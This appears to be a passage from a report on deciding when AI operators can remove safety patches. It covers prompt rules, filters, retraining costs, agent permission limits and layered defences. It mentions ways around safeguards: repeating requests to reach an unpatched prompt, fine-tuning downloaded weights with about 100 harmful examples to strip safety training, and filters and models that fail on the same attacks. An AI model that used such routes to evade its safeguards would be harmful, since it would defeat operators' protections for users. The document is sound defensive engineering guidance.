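Operators sometimes have to restore a patch they removed. The prompt for Opus 4.6 included an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped it for Opus 4.7, presumably because the model no longer overused them. Less than five months later, the same instruction appeared in the prompt for Fable 5.1, with an added explanation that such words sound disingenuous. Fable is a different line of models, so removing the instruction from Opus wasn't necessarily a mistake. But because a new model may need an old patch, operators should keep a patch's test cases after removing the patch and run them on every new model.

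The lack of published reasons matters more when a rule protects users. Fable 5's prompt told the model not to thank people merely for reaching out or encourage them to keep talking to it. Fable 5.1's prompt no longer includes these rules. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, suggests that they may have made conversations end abruptly or, at worst, reduced use of the product. An employee who inherited the prompt without a register could be just as unsure why the rules were removed.

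Anthropic has also replaced rules with more precise ones. Fable 5's prompt listed income, debts and similar details as sensitive information. The new version adds that the model may store rent, bills, budgets and savings goals. Breunig infers that the old definition had caused enough trouble to justify a rewrite. If so, Anthropic reduced the rule's false positives while keeping its protection, much as it did when it rewrote Fable 5's biology classifier.

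Other rules have become shorter. The old prompt included suggested numbers of web searches (1 for a single fact, 3 to 5 for a medium task and 5 to 10 for deeper research), and the new one replaces them with an instruction to run as many as the answer needs. Breunig thinks the newer model may have followed the numbers too literally. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports a much larger reduction for the coding assistant. Anthropic's Tariq Shihipar said that Fable 5 generation models work better with a smaller prompt and that examples tend to constrain them.

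Most of these changes affect style or quality, so they are an imperfect guide to removing safety patches. Users will probably complain if an operator wrongly removes an instruction about style, but the first people to notice that a fraud filter was wrongly removed may be fraudsters, who have no reason to report it.

### Testing whether a patch can go

No AI company seems to have published a complete procedure for removing a safety patch, so the steps below are a recommendation based on OWASP's advice and on what companies do with other kinds of instruction.

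The operator starts with a test copy of the whole system, including the current model and every other patch. It runs the saved attacks and a large sample of harmless requests with the patch on, then again with the patch off. It should run each attack several times and also look for new attacks that work with the patch off, as Google did with Gemini 2.5.

When a new model arrives, removing patches one at a time can show which are still needed. An engineer at Anthropic first removed many parts of the software around a coding agent at once, but the simplified version performed worse and the engineer couldn't tell which parts had mattered. Removing one component at a time worked better. With the newer Opus 4.6, the agent no longer needed the software to divide its work into short stages. It still needed a separate planning step, without which it built less ambitious programs. A checking step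 was still useful, but only for tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone. Overlapping safety patches, however, still need to be tested as a group.

The results suggest four decisions:

| Attacks with the patch off | Harmless requests the patch blocks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Still fail | Many | Remove it |
| Still fail | Few | Remove it, unless the possible harm justifies a second layer |
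| Succeed | Many | Replace it with a narrower patch |
| Succeed | Few | Keep it |

If the tests support removing a filter, the operator can first switch it to "log only", so that it labels requests without blocking them, as in Uber's shadow mode. OWASP recommends this mode for introducing a virtual patch, and it works equally well for removing one. Staff can check whether the requests that the filter would have blocked lead to any harm. According to OWASP's cheat sheet, many people keep old patches because the patches identify and record attacks better than the application does. A filter left in log-only mode can keep doing this without blocking anyone, although the operator still has to pay for the computing.

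A sentence in a system prompt can't run in log-only mode, because it doesn't produce a separate decision. The operator can instead give a small share of users the prompt without that sentence. It should choose them by account rather than by request. If 5% of requests went to the unpatched prompt at random, an attacker who sent the same request 20 times would have a 64% chance of reaching it at least once.

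Anthropic adopted similar precautions for Claude Code after its length limit hurt the quality of the model's code. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable also go through a trial before wider release (a "soak period") and then a gradual rollout. These measures could catch harm from removing a patch as well as from adding one.

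A live trial is unsuitable if one successful attack could cause a disaster, since even log-only mode would let that attack through. In other cases, the operator can extend the removal to everyone while keeping the old patch ready to restore.

### When retraining pays for itself

Suppose patch P-14 costs $1,500 a day in computing, staff time and business lost when it blocks real suppliers. After retraining, the operator could use a looser filter that costs $300 a day, saving $1,200 a day. A separate retraining run costing $300,000 would pay for itself in 250 days. If the operator could instead add the examples to a planned run at an extra cost of $60,000, the savings would cover that cost in 50 days.

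Both periods start when the retrained model goes into service. If preparing the separate run took 60 days, the operator would break even 310 days after deciding to go ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently gone 7 to 12 weeks between versions. At that pace, newer models would replace the retrained one well before the operator broke even, and the saving would continue only if each new model kept the fix.

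Waiting for the planned run costs $1,200 a day in lost savings. If the separate run delivered the fix 40 days sooner, it would save $48,000 but cost $240,000 more. On these figures, the operator should keep the patch and wait.

The calculation so far leaves out the attacks that get through and the side effects of retraining. Suppose the attacks that the patch misses cost $2,000 a day, and retraining would halve that cost. Suppose also that retraining might make the assistant worse at reading invoices, which would cost $800 a day.

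| What the operator counts | Net saving per day | Separate run | Planned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch costs only | $1,200 | 250 days | 50 days |
| Patch costs and fewer missed attacks | $2,200 | 136 days | 27 days |
| Patch costs and worse invoice reading | $400 | 750 days | 150 days |
| All three | $1,400 | 214 days | 43 days |

If the side effect cost more than $2,200 a day, retraining would never pay for itself, even with fewer missed attacks. The operator won't know this cost until it has trained and tested the new model, so an early estimate should include a range.

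The method is of little use for catastrophic risks, because its answer depends on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate well enough. A one-in-a-million daily chance of a $1 billion disaster adds $1,000 a day to the expected cost of a weakness, while a one-in-100,000 chance adds $10,000.

### Four situations with different answers

| Situation | Lasting fix | What to do with the patch |
|---|---|---|
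| Narrow, low-harm jailbreak | Examples in the next planned training run | Use one only if it blocks few harmless requests, then test removing it |
| Risk of catastrophic misuse | Training, filters, monitoring and access limits together | Keep it unless the model turns out not to have the dangerous ability |
| Agent with excessive permissions | A fixed limit on what the agent can do | Keep the limit as the repair |
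| Downloadable weights | Training before release, or not releasing the weights | Don't rely on it outside the company's own service |

The break-even calculation works well for a narrow, low-harm jailbreak because the operator can estimate most of the costs and a mistake is tolerable. The operator may find that neither a patch nor a separate training run is worth the money.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including filters, against helping people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and published a condition for removing them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections as a precaution, because the company had not yet decided whether the model was capable enough to need them. It reserved the right to turn them off if further tests showed that the model's capabilities were below the company's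 danger threshold. Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't be enough to meet this condition, because the model would have to be unable to give help that reaches the threshold.

Anthropic combined real-time classifiers with slower monitoring, a bug bounty programme and searches of public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers within "days to weeks" of finding a new jailbreak, depending on the threat.

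Developers can also vary filters between customers more easily than weights. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards on abilities that are useful for both defence and attack. Mythos lacks those safeguards, and only approved organisations can use it. If Anthropic trained those abilities out of the shared model, approved organisations would lose them too, and serving both groups would require two sets of weights.

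If an agent has excessive permissions, the fault is in the software around the model, so changing that software can fix it completely. For the invoice assistant, the fix is the list of approved payees.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains how to build limits like this. If an agent acts by writing general computer commands, the surrounding software receives only a line of text and can't easily distinguish a payment from a file search. A dedicated payment tool supplies the payee and the amount as separate fields, which ordinary code can check. Anthropic recommends asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. OpenAI does this in its Atlas browser for purchases and emails, and advises users to limit which websites the agent can use while logged in.

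Even these limits need occasional review. *Agent Harness Design* encourages developers to keep asking, "what can I stop doing?" It mentions one alternative to some dedicated tools, a Claude Code mode in which a second copy of Claude judges whether each command is safe. But it recommends this mode only where users trust the general direction of the task, and says dedicated tools still have a role in some high-stakes actions. After a year without problems, the invoice assistant's operator might raise the amount that needs approval but keep the payee list.

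If a company lets people download a model's weights, whoever runs the model can leave out its filters and system prompt. Safety training is part of the weights, but Li and colleagues showed that users can undo much of it with as few as 100 harmful examples. The company can release a better version later but can't recall the copies people have. It therefore needs to assess the risks before release, assuming that some users will remove both kinds of protection. A business that runs a downloaded model for its own customers can still patch its own service.

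Theft creates the same problem for a company that keeps its weights private. Anthropic's 2025 protections include limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a requirement that two people authorise certain access. These measures help prevent anyone from running the model without its filters, though they don't make the model itself safer.

### Whether to keep both layers

In the break-even example, the operator keeps a filter that costs $300 a day even after retraining. Removing it would shorten the payback period for the separate run from 250 to 200 days. The operator has to decide whether keeping the filter as a second layer is worth about $110,000 a year.

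The main argument for keeping a filter after retraining the model is that the model will sometimes fail. Ming and colleagues point out that safety training provides no further defence once an attacker gets around it. A filter also provides some protection if a later training run accidentally undoes the fix. Anthropic's browser tests also supported combining a filter with training.

How much the filter adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the model. Suppose the retrained model resists 950 of 1,000 attacks, leaving 50 that succeed, and the filter catches 900 of the 1,000 when tested alone. If their failures are independent, about 5 attacks will get past both. If the filter misses every attack that beats the model, all 50 will get through and the filter will add nothing. The operator therefore needs to test the filter on those 50 attacks, as Karne recommends.

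Suppose a filter costs $300 a day and the service receives 1,000 attacks a month, of which the filter stops 30 that would otherwise have succeeded. The operator is paying about $9,000 a month, or $300 for each attack stopped. That is well worth paying if each attack would have sent $5,000 to a thief, but far too much to prevent a rude answer. The daily cost should also include the harm from wrongly blocked requests, or the filter will look like better value than it is.

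Both layers could plausibly fail on the same attacks because companies often build them from the same material. OpenAI used one automated attacker to improve both the Atlas agent and the safeguards around it. This is efficient, but neither layer will have been trained on the kinds of attack that the automated attacker never finds. Similarly, if an operator used the same language models to write examples for the filter and for retraining, both layers could be weak in any language those models handle poorly, as Sangfor's filter was.

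A language model used to check another can also make the same errors of judgement. The Anthropic engineer who simplified the coding agent found that a separate Claude model, used as a tester, sometimes identified real faults and then dismissed them as unimportant. The engineer had to adjust the tester's instructions several times to make it strict enough, but this was much easier than teaching the agent to criticise its own work. The experiment was about software quality, but a safety filter based on the same model as the assistant could have similar trouble.

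An operator can make shared failures less likely by building the layers in different ways. It might use a filter from another model family, reserve some attacks for training only the filter, or ask people who speak other languages to write examples. For the invoice assistant, the payee list is probably the best second layer, because checking it doesn't require interpreting the email.
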